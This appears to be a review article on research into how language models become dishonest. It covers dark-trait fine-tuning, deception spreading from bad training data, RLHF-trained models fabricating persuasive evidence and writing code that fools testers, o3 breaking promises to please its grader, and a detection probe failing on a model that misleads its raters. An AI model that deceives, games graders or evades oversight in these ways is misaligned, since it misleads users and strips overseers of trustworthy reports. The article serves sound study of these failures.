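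| Version | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Trained on Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Trained on narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Trained on psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| Trained on all three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every trained version scored higher on all three dark traits, and each scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on. The Machiavellian version even scored higher on psychopathy than the version trained on psychopathy, though the researchers had to drop 20 of the psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because of the company's rules. The models seem to have learned to be bad people in general, with only slight differences depending on the trait they were trained on.

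The change also appeared outside questionnaires. In dilemmas where harming someone both broke a moral rule and had worse consequences, the Machiavellian versions endorsed the harm 54 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for untrained models. In a game where a false message earned the sender money at another player's expense, the narcissistic versions lied in an average of 1.62 out of three rounds, up from 1.03.

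Lulla and colleagues say these patterns closely mirror human ones, which is partly right. In people, too, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism, and people with higher Machiavellianism endorsed more harm in dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good. The match between narcissism and lying is much weaker than it sounds. The researchers tried to predict each person's narcissism from the other measures, including lying, and tested the predictions on people they had held back. The result was

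R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)² = −0.09.

A negative R² means that guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate. The models therefore reproduced a very weak human pattern. For psychopathy, by contrast, R² was 0.54.

This study shows that very little training can bring out a cluster of antisocial traits. The 36 items are too few to have taught the models what such people are like, so the models must have learned that earlier. The study doesn't show that ordinary assistants have these traits, since the researchers deliberately selected the traits.

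### One bad sample in a hundred

A model can learn to be dishonest from training examples that contain no lies. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice. They then compared its answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure, for example when it had to sell a product that an investigation had found to contain harmful substances. A reply counted as dishonest only if it contradicted the model's neutral answer, so a reply that was merely confused about the facts would not have qualified.

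On one part of this test, the model scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. With medical advice instead of mathematics, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On another part, however, training on wrong mathematics did not make the model less honest.

In practice, bad training examples are more likely to be mixed with good ones than used alone. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data and found that a 1 percent share cut the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25 percent, but Llama's by only 8 percent. In a second test, which looked for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its final answer, Llama's rate of deception did not rise steadily with the share of bad samples. It was 25.7 percent with no bad samples, 21.1 percent when the share was 5 percent, 30.6 percent at 30 percent and 26.7 percent at 50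 percent. The evidence that a few bad samples are enough to make a model less honest is therefore stronger for Qwen than for small models in general.

On the persona account, the spread happens because someone who gives bad medical advice is also more likely to lie to customers. A more mundane explanation is that the training taught the model to avoid the answer it would normally give, and that this habit carried over. The educational version of the insecure code suggests a way to test these explanations. If the spread disappears when users in the training data explicitly ask for wrong medical answers, such as for a quiz, then the habit alone can't be the cause, and what the answers imply about the speaker matters.

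### Rewards from people who make mistakes

In all these experiments, a fault spread because the training data contained examples of bad behaviour. A model can also become misleading when every developer involved wants honest answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. If c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

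approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f.

A model can raise its score by being right more often, which increases c, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases f. If half of the answers are correct, raising f from 40 to 65 percent adds 12.5 percentage points of approval without any more correct answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both with ordinary rewards that imitate human judgement. They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge the models' work from before and after training, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program.

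| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward based on careful raters | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward based on public chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more persuasive, with made-up statistics and fewer contradictions. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the few simple tests the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

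When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the model misled people far less often and gave more right answers. This changed the reward but not the pretraining text, so the reward must have caused much of the problem. The human faults that matter here are the raters'. People in a hurry trust confident answers, and the model learned to exploit this. It could have done so without intending anything, and the study doesn't show that it represented its answers as false.

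Hu and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a model acting as a therapist. Other models played the clients, some with biased ideas about what they needed, and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the therapist on the highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9 percent when no clients were biased, 30.5 percent when a tenth were, 28.8 percent when a fifth were and 36.5 percent when all were. Only the last is a large change, and real clients might rate a therapist differently.

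### Apples with corners

A model can also learn from rewards to give false answers only where its judge is mistaken. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained models with a judge that rewarded false answers about fruit but was otherwise reliable. They chose fruit because there are few popular myths about it, so models were unlikely to have learned the falsehoods in pretraining.

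The larger models were better at confining their false answers to fruit, and they needed fewer of the judge's errors to learn this. GPT-3.5 did about equally well whether fruit made up 25, 50 or 75 percent of the training questions, while a much smaller model did far better at 75 percent than at 25. When all the training questions were about fruit, models gave false answers on every subject. GPT-3.5 also learned to repeat its false answers when questioned. After reading that apples are round, it answered that they were square, and when asked if it was sure, it answered "definitely square".

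To test whether the models believed their false answers or were lying, Hofstätter and colleagues changed the text before the question. GPT-3.5 said apples were high in potassium after reading that they were low in it, and said they were not a good source after reading the opposite. A model that believed either claim should have kept to it or accepted what it had read. GPT-3.5 contradicted the text each time, which showed that it had registered the truth and was using it to choose a false answer.

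That is one part of a lie, but a rule such as "contradict the passage" would produce the same answers without any aim to mislead. The researchers did not test for intent, and they report the potassium case as an example, not as a measured rate. After one Llama model had trained only on examples about fruit, placing two correct answers about other subjects before the question raised its truthfulness from 15 to 48 percent. The persona hypothesis about truthful sources would predict such an effect, so even a fault learned from rewards may depend on the persona the model adopts.

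### Keeping a promise when honesty pays

By 2026, much of post-training used automatic graders, which are programs or other models that score a model's work on tasks such as coding. A model could learn to do what its developers intend or to work out what the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described the grader as rewarding finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership as valuing honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences.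 Putting these claims in a prompt might have failed, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
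| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the later version already broke the promise at about the 87 percent rate in the table. The 9 percent is therefore more striking, because the model could keep its promises and did so when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, even though the documents said that the company's leaders preferred the opposite. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning. Documents about honesty may make any model think about honesty more, so the numbers don't cleanly measure how honest the model usually is. The difference between the copies is better evidence, since both read such documents.

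Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise over training on a set of 14 coding tests, while sensitivity to other authorities changed little. The researchers also measured a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It was more responsive to its grader than the unmodified model, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33. The released o3 had further training, so these results don't measure how it treated users.

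A model that attends to its grader scores well, so training strengthens that attention. The same incentive would apply to a network trained without human text. Pretraining text is full of students and employees who try to please their examiners, so on the persona account, the reward could have selected such a character. But this adds little to the simpler explanation.

### Do models lie the way people do?

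If a model's dishonesty comes from imitating people, it should vary with circumstances as people's dishonesty does. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on dilemmas in which honesty means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time and, like people, did so less often as the potential loss grew.

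Yuan and colleagues cite research by Valerio Capraro and others in which people became less honest when they had time to deliberate. Models from several families instead became more honest when they reasoned in writing first, and in general, the longer they reasoned, the more honest they became.

One possible explanation is that models imitate written deliberation. People who talk themselves into a lie seldom write down every step, while people who write at length about a moral dilemma tend to recommend the decent option. But Yuan and colleagues found that the content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect. When another model read the reasoning with the decision removed, it correctly guessed about 97 percent of the honest decisions but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Deceptive answers were also less stable, flipping much more often than honest ones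 when the researchers reworded the dilemma, let the model try again or added random noise to its internal activity. The researchers' suggested explanation, which nobody has proposed for human honesty, is that reasoning works partly by moving a model between answers until it settles on its most stable one, which is usually honest.

The effect may depend on the situation. In these dilemmas, models had to choose which option to recommend, and an assistant's training probably favours recommending honesty. In Ackerman's game, where the rules allowed lying, reasoning helped models lie more effectively, and o3's reasoning often led it to break a promise.

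Another result looks more human. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a test in which GPT-5 would end up with a budget of $4 million if it lied and $3 million if it didn't. It lied 26 percent of the time when it already had the $4 million and stood to lose $1 million, but only 2 percent of the time when the test presented the same outcomes as a possible gain. Economists have long found that people also care more about losses than about equal gains. A developer would have little reason to train this into a model, so human text is a plausible source. This is one result from an informal study, and running the same test on a base model would help confirm the source.

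### Which faults come from text

Common misconceptions are the clearest example of a fault that models learn from people. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that the larger models of the time were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if better prediction of human text includes better prediction of human mistakes. Later training has changed how assistants answer such questions. A model that repeats a misconception is making an error, though, and is not necessarily misrepresenting anything.

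Models also seem to learn broad malice from text, although it takes later training to bring it out. Besides the toxic persona feature, the best evidence is an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) that Marks and colleagues describe. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the eventual assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. The people who wrote about AI villains were not describing their own faults, so "human fault" only partly describes what the model learns.

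Models mislead raters and please graders mostly because of later training. Wen and colleagues reduced the misleading by changing the reward, and o3's tendency to please graders grew as its training continued. Models still get the ability to do these things from text, since a model that had never read an argument couldn't invent a persuasive statistic.

The two sources can also act one after the other. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study in which models that learned to cheat for reward became misaligned more widely. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character. The models learned to cheat from the reward, and what they had learned from text about cheats then made them misaligned in other ways.

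Some false answers may have no human counterpart. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be sincere in saying he doesn't know, so the user would get a false impression even though neither character lied.

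A detector built to recognise a lying character could miss a case like that. Wen and colleagues found a related problem with a probe that compares "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" In an earlier study, the probe had detected almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to sabotage code was doing so. An improved version did little better than guessing on the model whose training had unintentionally taught it to mislead its raters.
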